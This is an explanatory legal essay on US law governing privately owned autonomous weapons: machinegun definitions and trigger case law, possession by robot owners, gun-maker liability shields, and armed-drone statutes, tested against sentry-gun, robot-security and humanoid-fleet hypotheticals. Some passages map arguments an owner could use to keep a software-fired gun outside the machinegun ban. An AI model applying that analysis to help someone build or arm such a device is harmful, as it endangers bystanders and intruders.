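# Legal limits on private ownership of autonomous robotic force

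## What privately owned autonomous force is, and which laws could reach it

Private ownership of autonomous force means that a person or company, rather than a state, owns machines that can find a target and use force on it without a human deciding each time. Armed forces have had such machines for decades. *Killer robots are on the horizon* (Duncan 2026) gives the example of the Close-In Weapon System, a ship-based cannon that the US military uses to shoot down incoming missiles. Private ownership is coming later, and the laws that might govern it are scattered across rules on machineguns, booby traps, private armies, security guards and mercenaries. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules assuming that a human would operate the weapon. The question of which laws apply is most pressing in the United States, which allows its residents more private weaponry than other countries do.

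### Which decisions the machine makes

The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and note that the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch share it. Similarly, an autonomous fighting system is a machine, with any owner, that can select a target and apply force to it once switched on, without a human deciding on that particular use of force. The force need not be lethal. Saying that the machine "decides" is shorthand for a program taking in sensor readings and producing output that moves the gun.

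The definition also covers simple machines. Lundgren and Wood point out that even a landmine counts on the standard view. Autonomy therefore depends on which steps the machine carries out. Any use of force involves noticing a person or object, classifying it as a target, aiming, firing and stopping, and a machine may do some of these and leave the rest to a human. A gun that tracks people by itself but waits for a human at a screen to approve each shot is a remote-controlled system. If the owner turns off the approval step in the software, the same gun becomes an autonomous fighting system. This is a problem for the law, because an inspector who looked only at the hardware would see no difference.

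An automatic weapon is different from an autonomous one. US federal law defines a machinegun as a weapon that fires more than one shot automatically, without manual reloading, by a single function of the trigger. A soldier with a machinegun still chooses whom to shoot. A self-aiming rifle that fires one round at each person it selects is autonomous, but it is hard to say whether it is also a machinegun.

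Unarmed robots can be highly autonomous at tasks such as walking, driving or sorting parcels without being weapons. Lundgren and Wood imagine an insurgent who removes the crash-avoidance system from a self-driving car and sends it through the gates of a military base. They would say the car is "being used as" an autonomous weapon system, but resist saying that it is one. The distinction matters because a rule based on momentary use could bring ordinary cars under weapons law, while a rule based only on design would not cover the attack.

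A law's reach depends heavily on how it defines an autonomous weapon. In 2017 the British defence ministry reserved the term "autonomous" for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to state that it had no fully autonomous weapons. A private owner facing prosecution would have good reason to argue for an equally strict definition. A United Nations expert group has since agreed a definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons that refers to loss of life, which might exclude a drone that fires pepper balls. Lundgren and Wood include the words "if properly functioning" in their definition. Without them, a homeowner whose sentry gun had a dead sensor on the day of the police search could argue that the gun was unable to select targets and so fell outside the definition.

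The owner holds the machine as property, while the operator switches it on, sets its task or controls it. The two may be different people or companies. A lessee possesses a robot without owning it, and a software supplier may be able to disable a weapon without owning any part of it.

### Machines already in private hands

In January 2025 a video spread online of a rifle that took spoken orders. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Shuts Down Developer Who Made AI-Powered Gun Turret* reports that its builder, an engineer who goes by STS 3D, had linked it to ChatGPT through a service that lets outside software exchange speech with OpenAI's model. When he told it that they were under attack from the front left and front right, it turned and fired at the nearby walls. The rounds appeared to be blanks, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* (2025). He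 chose the moment and rough direction and the software worked out the rest, so the turret was closer to remote control than the headlines suggested. OpenAI then revoked his access for breaching its terms of service, as The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks developer who linked ChatGPT to weapons system* reports. This limit comes from a private contract and restrains only builders who need the supplier. It would not stop someone who ran a freely downloadable model on a home computer.

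The Ohio company Throwflame began selling a flamethrowing robot dog, the Thermonator, in April 2024 for less than $10,000 (Nieberg, *Update the safety brief*). The buyer both owns and operates it. It is remote-controlled and has a range of up to 30 feet (IoT World Today, *Flamethrowing Robot Dog Goes on Sale*). The machine avoids obstacles by itself, but a person aims and lights the flame. The Californian television station KERO reported that it is legal to own because federal law does not regulate flamethrowers or class them as firearms, though Maryland requires a licence and California restricts their range to ten feet. It is also unclear which agency would regulate them. In *Are “Personal Flamethrowers” Under the Jurisdiction of the CPSC?* (2015), the law firm Mintz considered flamethrowers without robots. It reasoned that if the federal firearms bureau disclaimed jurisdiction, the Consumer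 Product Safety Commission, which handles fire and electrical hazards in household goods, was the likely remaining candidate.

Public money already funds a third kind of machine. Campus Guardian Angel, a startup in Austin, Texas, stations small remote-controlled drones in schools to confront an attacker. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) describes a system in which a staff member is meant to press an alert button, and pilots in Austin then take over the drones and try to get them to the attacker within 15 seconds. The drones can fire pepper balls and ram the attacker at high speed. In Central Florida Public Media's *Three Florida school districts to test drones to protect against active shooters* (2025), the company's chief executive said the drones would first sound a siren and tell the attacker to surrender, then use pepper spray. The company's crew flies the drones whether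 a school leases or buys them, so the owner and operator can be different parties. As of May 2026, nobody had used the drones in a real shooting.

The law has mostly helped school-safety drone programs. Florida's legislators have committed more than $1.1 million over two years, according to WJXT's *Florida approves $564K for school‑safety drone program; state spending tops $1M* (2026), and Georgia's have approved about $550,000. Restraint has come from outside the legislatures. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Axon Enterprise dropped its own plan for taser-carrying drones in 2022 after a mass resignation from its ethics board, whose members feared that the devices would stun innocent students or be hacked. The digital-rights group EFF similarly argues that whether police drones carry weapons currently depends more on manufacturers' ethical commitments than on legislation.

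Foundation, a San Francisco company that wants to build humanoid soldiers, attracts the most attention, but its claims also need the most discounting. In May 2026 it released footage of its Phantom robot loading a mortar. Its chief executive, Sankaet Pathak, told Duncan that he envisions gradually reducing human involvement where a robot has less than a minute to act. The current robot is still some way from that. Tangermann (2026), in *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying*, puts the number built at around ten and judges that the Phantom does not look ready to hold a gun. An unsigned local report, Focal News' *SoMa Robotics Startup Pivots from Factories to Battlefields* (2026), says the robot failed to finish the mortar task in 15 minutes during a visit in July.

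Semafor and other outlets repeated Foundation's account of a $24 million Pentagon contract and tests in Ukraine. Focal News found no such contract with Foundation in federal spending records, only four contracts with a subsidiary, worth $3.22 million in total. A journalist who travelled with the team said they never crossed the Ukrainian border. Foundation still plans to start testing weaponised versions of its humanoid robots in 2027, according to Politis' *Humanoid Combat Robots Could Deploy as Soon as 2027*.

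So far, the armed humanoid is mostly an intention. Congress is considering a defence bill that would tell the Pentagon to "maximize" its use of autonomous systems while keeping human commanders responsible for the use of force. Those instructions would apply to a government department, so they would not govern the robot while its maker, Foundation, still owned it and kept it in its workshop.

### Three test cases

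None of these machines is clearly a privately owned autonomous fighting system. Three hypothetical cases come closer, each with a different owner and degree of armament.

A homeowner in the United States lawfully owns a semi-automatic rifle and fixes it to a computer-controlled mount overlooking the garden. The owner switches the system on at night and goes to bed. If its software classifies someone on the lawn as an intruder, it fires without anyone approving the shot. The Next Web's *Does the right to bear arms cover AI guns and killer robots?* (2021) describes a comparable device, a sentry gun that a Syrian man built in 2018 to follow heat signatures. The same article contrasts a shotgun on a tripwire with a system that could tell a mail carrier from a police officer or an intruder. The hypothetical homeowner's case is meant partly to test whether the law should treat the two differently.

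The next owner is a state-licensed security company with a contract to guard an American warehouse complex. It owns thirty wheeled robots that carry firearms and ten drones that carry pepper spray. An employee in a control room switches the fleet on at dusk. The software picks out trespassers, warns them, and uses force on those who do not leave. The employee can halt a robot but does not approve each use of force, and the Pentagon's definition expressly counts such supervised systems as autonomous. The weapons in this example are hypothetical, but commercial robot security already exists. *This $17 Million Robot Security Deal Might Be The Biggest Ever* (Koetsier, 2026) reports an October 2026 deal by the robot maker Asylon.

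In the last case, one company owns ten thousand humanoid robots and leases them to warehouses, shops and households across the United States. Customers switch them on and give them everyday tasks, but the company writes the software, and its engineers can send one order to all ten thousand at once. No robot carries a weapon, though each is strong enough to lift an adult. The robots are not fighting systems as they stand, but if the company ordered them to block a road or hold people down, they would raise the problem of the self-driving car on a large scale. Ten thousand is a small number compared with the industry's ambitions. Foundation aims to make at least 40,000 robots a year by the end of 2027, according to humanoid.guide's *Foundation Robotics tests Phantom for military humanoid roles*.

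### The state's claim on force and the kinds of law behind it

In a 1919 lecture, the sociologist Max Weber defined the state as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force in its territory. Under this definition, private people can still use force lawfully, as when householders defend themselves or guards restrain thieves, but only as far as the state's law allows. Private owners of force have always needed other people to carry their weapons, and those people could refuse. Robots remove that need, so some writers fear a coup by whoever owns enough of them.

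States enforce their claim through several kinds of rule, and a machine can be lawful under one and unlawful under another. Some rules forbid possession and others forbid use. A possession offence is complete as soon as someone has the forbidden item, even if they never use it. Legislators often cover both, as in a Florida Senate bill that bars a person from "possessing or operating" a drone carrying a weapon of mass destruction. Autonomous machines make possession and use harder to distinguish, because the owner's last act may be to switch the machine on hours before it fires.

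The state prosecutes a crime, must prove it beyond reasonable doubt, and can imprison the offender. In a civil case the injured person sues, usually for money, and needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. One shot from the sentry gun could lead to both a prosecution and a civil suit. The defendant in either case is a person or a company, not the gun, and for many crimes the prosecutor must also prove what the defendant intended or knew.

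The United States also has two layers of legislation, federal and state. Congress can legislate only under powers the Constitution grants it, such as those over taxation and interstate commerce, while each state has a general power to protect public safety. An owner has to obey both federal and state law, and valid federal law prevails where they conflict. Congress usually leaves gaps that states fill in different ways, as Maryland and California did for the robot dog.

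Lastly, treaties bind the states that join them and seldom apply to private owners until a government passes a domestic law to implement them. Governments have debated a treaty on autonomous weapons for over a decade and agreed in November 2026 to start drafting rules, but for now only domestic law would apply to a homeowner with a sentry gun.

The bodies of law that could apply, and the question that each raises, are these:

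| Body of law | Question for a privately owned machine |
|---|---|
| Federal firearms law | Does software that fires a gun repeatedly make it a machinegun? |
| Drone and robot statutes | May a private person put a weapon on this machine at all? |
| Second Amendment to the US Constitution | Is an autonomous weapon one of the "arms" that people have a right to keep? |
| Trap-gun rules, self-defence and civil liability | Who is responsible when a device injures someone and nobody was present to decide? |
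| Bans on paramilitary organisations (private groups that train or equip themselves as armed forces) | Can one owner with many robots count as a private army? |
| Posse Comitatus Act (the limit on using federal armed forces to enforce civilian law) and related rules | May a government police its citizens with military or hired robots? |
| Private security licensing | How much force may a guarding company use, and can a robot stand in for a licensed guard? |
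| Law on mercenaries and privateers | Does a definition that describes a person who fights for gain cover a company that sends machines? |
| Arms licensing, export controls and treaties | Is the machine a weapon of war, and who must approve its manufacture, sale or export? |

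## When an autonomous gun counts as a machinegun

When the homeowner connects a legal semi-automatic rifle to a camera and a motor, the resulting sentry gun may be a machinegun under a definition that Congress wrote in 1934 with gangsters in mind. If it is, the owner commits a federal felony by keeping it. If not, federal firearms law treats it much like an ordinary rifle, since the law has no intermediate category for guns that choose their own targets.

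### How federal law sorts weapons

Inventors developed the machinegun for battle in the late nineteenth century, and by the early 1930s John Dillinger was using machineguns to rob banks. Congress responded with the National Firearms Act of 1934, which made owners register machineguns and taxed each transfer. *Brief for the Petitioners*, by the government lawyers Prelogar, Boynton and colleagues, recounts this history and quotes a Senate report's view that only law officers had any reason to own a machinegun. The Act, as it appears in the U.S. Code, now also covers silencers and a class called destructive devices. It does not cover ordinary rifles, shotguns and pistols, or semi-automatic rifles of normal length, which reload themselves but need a new trigger pull for each shot.

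The Gun Control Act of 1968 also covers ordinary guns. It requires anyone in the business of making, importing or selling them to have a licence, and it bars nine categories of people, including those with a felony conviction, from possessing any gun.

In 1986 Congress made it a crime for any person to "transfer or possess a machinegun". One of the two exceptions to this ban, found in the U.S. Code's *Unlawful acts* at 18 U.S.C. 922(o), covers machineguns that people lawfully possessed before it took effect, so the private stock has been frozen at its 1986 level. A homeowner whose sentry gun is found to be a machinegun therefore could not make it legal by registering it. Some owners argue that the ban violates the Second Amendment, but a court reaches that argument only if the weapon is a machinegun.

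The other exception is for possession "by or under the authority of" the United States, a state or a local government. A company that builds an armed humanoid under a Pentagon contract could rely on it. A security company guarding a warehouse for a private customer could not, but it might qualify if a city hired it and authorised the weapons, since the exception does not require the holder to be a public employee.

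Explosives and very large guns belong to a separate class called destructive devices, which the U.S. Code defines to include bombs, grenades, mines, larger rockets and most weapons with a barrel more than half an inch across. A working mortar like the one Foundation filmed its Phantom robot loading would qualify. Congress introduced controls on these weapons in 1968 after finding that they had reached "armed groups who would supplant lawful authority", a finding still printed in the U.S. Code (2020). The 1986 ban does not cover destructive devices as such, so a private person can in principle register one. A drone carrying a grenade raises the same registration question as the grenade alone.

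### What counts as a trigger

Under 26 U.S.C. 5845(b), a machinegun is a weapon that shoots "automatically more than one shot ... by a single function of the trigger", is "designed to shoot" that way, or "can be readily restored" to do so. The definition also includes the frame of such a weapon and certain conversion parts, so a small piece of metal that cannot fire a shot can legally be a machinegun.

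Congress defined neither "trigger" nor "automatically", so courts have had to decide which part of a weapon is its trigger and what that part must do to complete one function.

The first issue, what counts as a trigger, arose because defendants replaced the usual metal lever with something else. Joseph Fleischli had built a minigun, a motor-driven weapon that fired between 2,000 and 6,000 rounds a minute once he turned on an electronic switch. He argued that a switch was not a trigger. Judge Rovner (2002), in *United States of America v. Joseph H. Fleischli*, called this argument "puerile". Her court held that a trigger is a mechanism used to start a firing sequence, because otherwise anyone could avoid the Act by replacing the lever with a button.

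The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) took the same view in Ruling 2004-5 (ATF, 2004). It classed the military minigun as a machinegun because one operation of the trigger starts an electric motor that keeps the barrels turning and firing. It excluded the original hand-cranked Gatling gun from the definition because the operator's hand controls the pace of fire.

The closest precedent for a sentry gun is *United States of America versus Ernest Carol Camp*. Camp put a motorised fishing reel inside the trigger guard of a semi-automatic rifle and added a switch behind the original trigger. When he pulled the switch, the reel worked the original trigger repeatedly until he let go or ran out of ammunition. Camp argued that the original trigger was still the real one and that it moved once for every shot. A district judge agreed and dismissed the charge, but Judge Barksdale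 (2003) reinstated it for the appeals court. He wrote that, on Camp's theory, people could turn firearms into machineguns as long as they did not destroy the original trigger. He distinguished Camp's device from spring devices that ATF regarded as legal, which push the trigger forward again but leave the shooter to pull it for each shot.

In *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court had to decide what one "function" of an ordinary trigger is. The case concerned bump stocks, which let a rifle slide back and forth against the shooter's finger. Recoil carries the trigger away from the finger, and the shooter's forward push on the barrel brings it back for the next shot. After a gunman in Las Vegas used rifles fitted with bump stocks to kill 58 people in 2017, ATF reclassified such rifles as machineguns.

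Six justices rejected that step after examining how the rifle fires. Pulling the trigger releases a spring-loaded hammer, which strikes the firing pin. The rifle ejects the spent cartridge, loads another and catches the hammer, which stays caught until the shooter lets the trigger move forward. The majority considered this cycle one function of the trigger, producing one shot however quickly the next cycle follows. An automatic version of the same rifle has an extra part that releases the hammer again while the shooter holds the trigger back. The majority added that a rifle with a bump stock does not fire "automatically" either, because the shooter has to keep pushing the rifle forward with the non-trigger hand.

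The three dissenting justices read "function of the trigger" as the human act that starts the firing. "A machinegun does not fire itself," Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote, so she focused on how a person could fire it. An autonomous gun does fire itself, in the sense that nobody is acting when the shot goes off. The majority also wrote of a shooter who engages the trigger. Neither opinion explains how a judge should rule when software fires the gun instead of a person.

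The majority in the Supreme Court's *Garland v. Cargill* (2024) did not overrule or mention *Camp*. In the argument transcript, Justice Elena Kagan asked Michael Cargill's own lawyer, Jonathan Mitchell, about a gun that keeps firing at the flip of a switch. He replied that it was clearly a machinegun and cited *Camp*. The two decisions can be read together if a court first identifies the part that starts the firing and then counts the shots that follow from one operation of that part.

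ATF no longer offers its own definition and relies instead on the statute and on case law such as *Cargill*. A rule published in the Federal Register (2026), which took effect on 6 May 2026, deleted two sentences that ATF had added to its regulations in 2018. One classed bump stocks as machineguns. The other explained "automatically" as the result of "a self-acting or self-regulating mechanism", which fairly describes targeting software, and a "single function of the trigger" as a single pull "and analogous motions".

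A builder can still ask ATF to classify a new weapon, but the process is voluntary and ATF can change its answer. Prelogar and colleagues describe the Akins Accelerator, a bump stock driven by an internal spring. ATF at first declined to call it a machinegun, then reversed itself in 2006 after looking at how the product worked when sold.

### Three readings of the sentry gun

Suppose three people cross the homeowner's lawn at different times in one night, while the system is armed and its owner is asleep. Each time, the software signals a small motor, which pulls the rifle's trigger once, and the rifle fires and reloads itself. The rifle has fired three shots after one human command. Whether it counts as a machinegun depends on whether those shots came from one function of the trigger or three.

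On one reading, the arming command is the trigger, and the sentry gun is a machinegun. This follows *Fleischli* and *Camp*, where the courts treated the switch that started the firing, not the metal lever, as the trigger. The second ground in *Cargill* would not help the owner either, because a person using a bump stock has to keep pushing the rifle forward, while the sentry gun fires as its owner sleeps.

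The best objection is that arming the system only sets it to watch for people. Camp's rifle fired when he pulled the switch and stopped when he released it. A sentry gun could stay armed for a year without firing, because someone has to walk into view before each shot. Mitchell's answers at the *Cargill* argument support this objection. He accepted that if a gun needs two buttons to fire, the two together are the trigger. The arming command is then like a button that the owner holds down all night, and each detection is like a new press of the other button, so three detections count as three presses, with one shot for each.

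At the same hearing, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a hypothetical close to the sentry gun, in which an owner leaves a machinegun unattended on his property, attached to a tripwire. Brian Fletcher, for the government, said that it would still meet the definition, because tripping the wire is one act by a person that starts many shots. Barrett's gun was fully automatic to begin with, which limits what his answer settles about the sentry gun. Fletcher also treated the person who trips the wire as the one who operates the trigger. By the same logic, each intruder would operate the trigger for the shot the sentry gun fires at him. Each operator would then fire only one shot, so the sentry gun would not be a machinegun.

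On a second reading, each firing signal is a separate function of the trigger, so the sentry gun is not a machinegun because each signal produces one shot. This reading best fits the mechanical analysis in *Cargill*. The rifle's lever goes through its full cycle three times, and the Supreme Court majority wrote that the definition does not depend on the type of human input that engages the trigger, or on whether the shooter has help. The majority compared a bump stock to "a shooter with a lightning-fast trigger finger", and a motor under software control could be described the same way.

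Camp's fishing reel is a problem for the argument that each signal counts separately. Its motor also pulled the lever once per shot, yet both sides in *Cargill* accepted that his rifle was a machinegun. If each signal did count separately, a program that sends ten signals a second would also be lawful, and the 1986 ban would be easy to evade. The owner could answer that the sentry gun's software, unlike Camp's reel, assesses a person before sending each signal. But the definition contains nothing about assessment, and software can repeat an assessment many times a second.

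Even so, a court might accept the argument. Fletcher told the Supreme Court that a federal district court in Texas had accepted a similar argument about forced reset triggers, which push the trigger forward mechanically after each shot. ATF had tied one of these triggers back with a zip tie, and the gun fired several bullets. The district court still counted a separate function of the trigger for each shot, because the trigger was moving back and forth imperceptibly.

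The last reading applies if the owner approves each shot on a screen. Three approvals are three functions, so this remote-controlled gun is not a machinegun. But if a menu setting can remove the approval step, the system resembles the M16, a military rifle that can switch between single shots and continuous fire. The M16 is a machinegun even while it is set to single shots. A maker who built both modes into the software would find it hard to deny that the weapon "is designed to shoot" without approval. The maker's position improves if the approval step is fixed and a buyer would have to rewrite the program to remove it. If an operator approves three targets with one click, the first reading applies, because one command produces three shots.

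No federal appeals court appears to have ruled on a gun fired by software. *Camp* gives prosecutors a strong case if the program can fire repeatedly at one person, as a useful sentry gun would need to do after a miss. The definition covers what a weapon can do as well as what it has done, and ATF established its case against Camp's rifle by test-firing two three-shot bursts. If the maker has limited the software to one shot per person, the second reading becomes more plausible. The owner could also invoke the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The appeals court in Cargill's case relied partly on that rule.

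A sentry gun that fires once and then shuts down until its owner rearms it is not a machinegun under any of these readings, even though it selects whom to shoot.

As Barksdale noted, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant knew of the features that made the weapon a machinegun, although ignorance of the law is no defence. An owner who wrote the firing program could hardly deny knowing how it worked. A buyer whose supplier removed the approval step in an update might have a good defence until they learned of the change.

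### What the definition leaves out

The definition of a machinegun concerns the relation between the trigger and the shots that follow. An autonomous weapon's other features matter only if they affect that relation.

In 2017 ATF classified a motorised glove as a machinegun. The glove's piston repeatedly pulls a rifle's trigger, and a humanoid robot's hand could make the same movement. But a single part counts as a machinegun only if its maker designed and intended it "solely and exclusively" for converting a weapon into a machinegun, and even a combination of parts must be designed and intended for conversion. Makers design humanoid hands to carry boxes and open doors, so a warehouse robot is not a conversion part merely because it could pull a trigger quickly.

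It is unclear whether a humanoid robot that picks up a semi-automatic rifle counts as part of the weapon or as the shooter. If it is part of the weapon, the combination resembles the rifle and reel in Camp. If it is the shooter, each pull of its finger is a new function of the trigger, and the rifle remains an ordinary semi-automatic. The statute refers to "any weapon" and does not define where the weapon ends, but a general-purpose machine that can put the rifle down seems less like part of it than a motor bolted to the trigger guard does.

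When an explosive device could have both a legitimate and an illegitimate use, federal law lets a jury consider the defendant's intent, as the judge instructed at Fleischli's trial. Fleischli said that his four cardboard tubes of explosive powder were fireworks, and the jury did not believe him. The firearms statutes have no similar test for a robot that might carry boxes or hold people down, because an unarmed robot is not a firearm or a destructive device.

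Targeting software is almost as hard to fit into the definition, because it does not change how many shots follow one function of the trigger, whether or not it can tell a mail carrier from a burglar. Software matters more when its purpose is to remove a safeguard. A file sold only to turn off the approval step does the same job as a conversion part. Whether a file can be a "part" at all is unsettled, since Congress wrote that provision with metal components in mind.

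Federal law also does not limit how many ordinary guns one person or company may own. Agents found about seventy-five firearms in Fleischli's home, and it was illegal for him to possess them because he was a convicted felon. The security company could buy thirty semi-automatic rifles for its thirty robots, and federal firearms law would treat them as thirty separate rifles, even if a single program aimed and fired them all. The definition of a machinegun also does not include a rate of fire. An ordinary shooter fires a semi-automatic rifle about 60 times a minute and an expert perhaps 180, while an M16 in automatic mode fires at least 700. The *Cargill* majority noted that Congress could have used such figures to define a machinegun but defined it by the function of the trigger instead. Justice Samuel Alito wrote in a concurring opinion that Congress could amend the law to cover bump stocks.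 Congress could also amend it to cover guns fired by software.

### Who possesses a gun that a robot carries

Most federal gun crimes depend on possession. A robot cannot possess anything in law, because the U.S. Code's *Definitions* defines a "person" under the Gun Control Act as an individual, a company or a similar body. Someone else must therefore possess the rifle the robot holds. Federal courts recognise actual possession, where a person physically holds an object, and constructive possession, where a person has the power and the intention to control an object elsewhere. The Supreme Court restated that test in *Henderson v. United States* in 2015.

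The sleeping homeowner easily meets the test. So does the security company, and its control-room employee may possess the same guns at the same time, because possession can be shared. The ten thousand humanoids are a harder case. If a customer puts a rifle into the hands of a leased robot, the customer possesses the rifle. The company that writes the software has the power to direct the robot, but does not intend to control a gun it does not know about. It would have that intention if its engineers learned of the rifle and ordered the robot to use it.

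The Gun Control Act bars some people, including convicted felons, from having guns. Under the test, a felon who owns an armed robot possesses its gun even if he never touches it. A felon whose wife owns the robot may also possess the gun if the robot obeys his voice and he means to use it. An engineer with a felony conviction could possess thirty rifles through a login to the company's control system. Ordering a robot to carry a gun across a state line would probably also count as transporting it. Fleischli was only a passenger in the van that towed his minigun to Missouri, but Judge Rovner held that he had transported the gun because the trip was his idea and he oversaw the loading.

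A felon can't avoid the ban on possessing guns by owning them through a company. On paper, Fleischli's in-laws and an associate had set up a licensed firearms manufacturer, and he claimed to be acting as its agent. Rovner rejected the claim because it would let a hypothetical "Felons, Inc." arm its employees at will. Her reasoning covers people who direct a company from behind the scenes. It would be harder to apply to a felon who owned shares in a robot security company but had no say over its machines.

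Robots open a gap in the law on hired protection. Under 922(h), an "individual" who knowingly works for a barred person may not possess a gun in the course of that job, so a felon's human bodyguard cannot lawfully carry one. If the felon rents an armed robot from a security company, no individual carries the gun. The company is a "person" under the Act, but Congress used the narrower word "individual" in this provision. Prosecutors could pursue the control-room employee, who would reply that he worked for the security company, not its customer. They could pursue the felon if he could direct the robot. If he could not, and the robot only guarded his house, the arrangement might well be legal.

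### Whether the gun makers' shield covers a robot maker

People injured by an autonomous gun may want to sue whoever built it. The Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act of 2005 blocks most civil suits against gun makers and sellers over harm that other people cause by misusing their products. In 2025 the Supreme Court applied it to end a suit by Mexico against American gun companies.

The shield covers firearms, ammunition and their component parts, and a manufacturer must hold a federal firearms licence to qualify. A company that makes unarmed humanoids does not qualify, even if a customer later gives one a rifle. A licensed company that sells a complete sentry gun has a good claim to protection, because its product is a firearm with extra equipment. The supplier of a motorised mount or a targeting program would have to persuade a court that it meets the licence requirement, which many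 accessory suppliers would not, and that its product is a component part of a firearm.

Even a company that the Act protects would have less protection for autonomous guns than for ordinary ones. The Act allows suits over design defects that cause injury when someone uses the product as intended. If a sentry gun mistakes a mail carrier for a burglar, the victim can point to an obvious defect. The maker of an ordinary gun can usually escape such a claim when the shooter committed a crime, because the Act treats a criminal "volitional act" that caused the discharge as the only legal cause of the injury. With a sentry gun, the last volitional act may have been switching it on hours earlier. The maker would have to argue that switching it on was a crime and caused the discharge.

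The maker's protection from lawsuits also depends on the trigger question. The Act does not protect a company that knowingly breaks a law on the sale or marketing of guns, if the breach caused the harm. Selling a new machinegun to a homeowner is such a breach. A company that sold sentry guns on the theory that each firing signal was a separate function of the trigger would rely on that theory both to avoid prosecution and to keep victims' suits out of court. The uncertainty in the law would help it against those suits, since the victims would have to prove that it had broken the law knowingly.

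## Statutes written for armed drones and armed robots

A newer group of laws regulates the machine that carries the weapon, which avoids the question of what counts as a trigger. Most of these laws cover only aircraft, but Massachusetts legislators are considering a bill that would also cover ground robots. Under that bill, the security company in the second test case would break the law before any of its machines used force.

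### The federal ban on flying an armed drone

Section 363 of the FAA Reauthorization Act of 2018 bars people from operating an unmanned aircraft "equipped or armed with a dangerous weapon". The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) enforces the ban. Its *Drones and Weapons, A Dangerous Mix* (2019) defines a dangerous weapon as any item that is used to cause death or serious bodily injury, or that could readily do so, and lists guns, bombs, fireworks and flamethrowers as examples. Fireworks count because they can cause such harm, even though they are made for entertainment.

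Flying an armed drone is illegal unless the head of the FAA authorises it. Anyone who flies one without that permission risks a civil penalty of up to $25,000 for each violation, but not prison, because Congress did not make the act a crime.

In section 363, Congress banned operating armed drones but not building, selling or owning them. A person could keep a drone with a pistol bolted to it in a garage without breaching the section, as long as it never flew. The section does not cover the sentry gun, the thirty wheeled robots or the humanoids, because none of them is an aircraft. Autonomy makes little difference for machines that fly, because federal aviation law treats causing or authorising a flight as operating the aircraft. The security company and the employee who switches on its drones at dusk could therefore both be operators, even though software flies the drones.

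Those ten drones carry pepper spray, which may or may not be a dangerous weapon. Most people recover from it fairly quickly. But another federal statute defines serious bodily injury to include extreme physical pain, and a court that borrowed that definition could well find that pepper spray causes such injury. One night's patrol by all ten drones might then count as ten violations, with penalties of up to $250,000.

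In 2022 the U.S. Department of Justice told Congress that the law was inadequate, writing that a fatal attack with an armed drone would violate section 363, "with a $25,000 civil penalty being the maximum sanction". That is the maximum under section 363, but someone who kills with a drone still commits murder under state law. The FAA had also warned that other criminal laws might apply. The gap is more serious before anyone is hurt. If police find a man flying a drone armed with a lawfully owned pistol over an empty park, the federal drone law provides only for a fine.

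The Department proposed a new crime, section 40B of the federal criminal code, for knowingly equipping, possessing, receiving, transferring, operating or producing an armed drone. Offenders would have faced up to ten years in prison, up to twenty if someone was injured, and life imprisonment or the death penalty if someone died. The section would also have applied to using an unarmed drone to cause serious injury, for instance by crashing it into a person, which section 363 does not cover. Congress did not adopt the proposal that year and does not appear to have created a general federal crime of arming a drone since.

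Prosecutors have not needed a statute on armed drones when the weapon was a bomb. In a debate that the Athol Daily News reported, the Massachusetts legislator Michael Day cited a Tennessee man caught in November 2024 preparing to attack an energy substation with a drone bomb. He also cited an Arizona teenager sentenced to prison in May 2026 for planning to detonate an explosive attached to a drone at a Phoenix pride parade. Both plots involved explosives, which federal law already controls tightly, so they are weaker evidence that existing law can deal with a drone carrying an ordinary gun.

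### State bans, and the gap on the ground

The best-known privately owned armed drone belonged to a Connecticut teenager. In 2015 he posted a video of a home-built drone firing a handgun, and later that year another of a drone with a flamethrower. Section 363 did not yet exist, so the FAA investigated under its general rules on reckless flying and had to ask a federal court to make him hand over documents. Popular Science's *Fear Not The Drone Apocalypse* reports that Connecticut quickly moved to outlaw such machines, and that states regulating drones had barred people from arming them.

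North Carolina, Nevada, Oregon, Vermont, Utah and Wisconsin all have some kind of ban on armed drones, and other states probably do too. North Carolina makes it a felony to possess or use a drone with a weapon attached, while Wisconsin punishes people who operate one. The teenager would have broken North Carolina's law just by having his drone, but Wisconsin's only by flying it.

No state appears to have a comparable law in force for robots on the ground. Boston Dynamics, which makes the robot dog Spot, described an earlier version of the Massachusetts bill as the first of its kind in the country. In June 2026, Mintz's *Massachusetts Advances Framework for Responsible Use of Robotics* still described the state's proposal as the farthest advanced. *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (Guariglia, 2026) makes a similar complaint about police machines.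 In a state that bans armed drones and counts pepper spray as a weapon, the security company would therefore have to ground its ten drones but could keep patrolling with thirty robots that carry firearms, unless some other law stopped it.

### What the Massachusetts bill would forbid

The Massachusetts House passed bill H.5444 in May 2026 by 155 votes to 1. The one opponent, Republican John Gaskey, did not speak against it. Legislators had filed similar bills in every session since 2017, according to the Athol Daily News.

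The Massachusetts Legislature's *An Act relative to civil rights and technology* (2026) defines a "robotic device" as a machine capable of "locomotion, navigation, movement or flight" that operates at a distance from whoever operates or supervises it. It may act on commands, sensor data or both. The same rule therefore covers remote-controlled robots and autonomous fighting systems, and it applies whether or not the owner has switched on a human approval step.

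The sentry gun is harder to classify because it never leaves its mount, so the homeowner could argue that a "robotic device" has to be able to travel. But the rifle swings to follow people, and the definition includes "movement" as an alternative to locomotion. An earlier version, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #248 to H4789*, referred to movement "on the ground" and defined aircraft separately. Legislators seem to have dropped those words to cover ground robots and drones with one definition. They may not have considered fixed guns at all, so a court would have broad wording and little evidence of what they intended for this case. If doubt remained, the rule of lenity would favour the homeowner.

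A "weapon" is any device designed to kill, injure or incapacitate people, or to threaten them with such harm. It expressly includes firearms, chemical irritants, projectiles that injure by impact, weaponised lasers and explosives. Pepper spray is plainly covered, which is not the case under section 363. The state definition is narrower than the federal one in another respect, because it depends on what a device was designed to do to people. The maker of the flamethrowing robot dog could argue that it designed the flame to burn weeds and melt snow. That argument would fail under the federal test, but the federal ban does not apply to walking robots.

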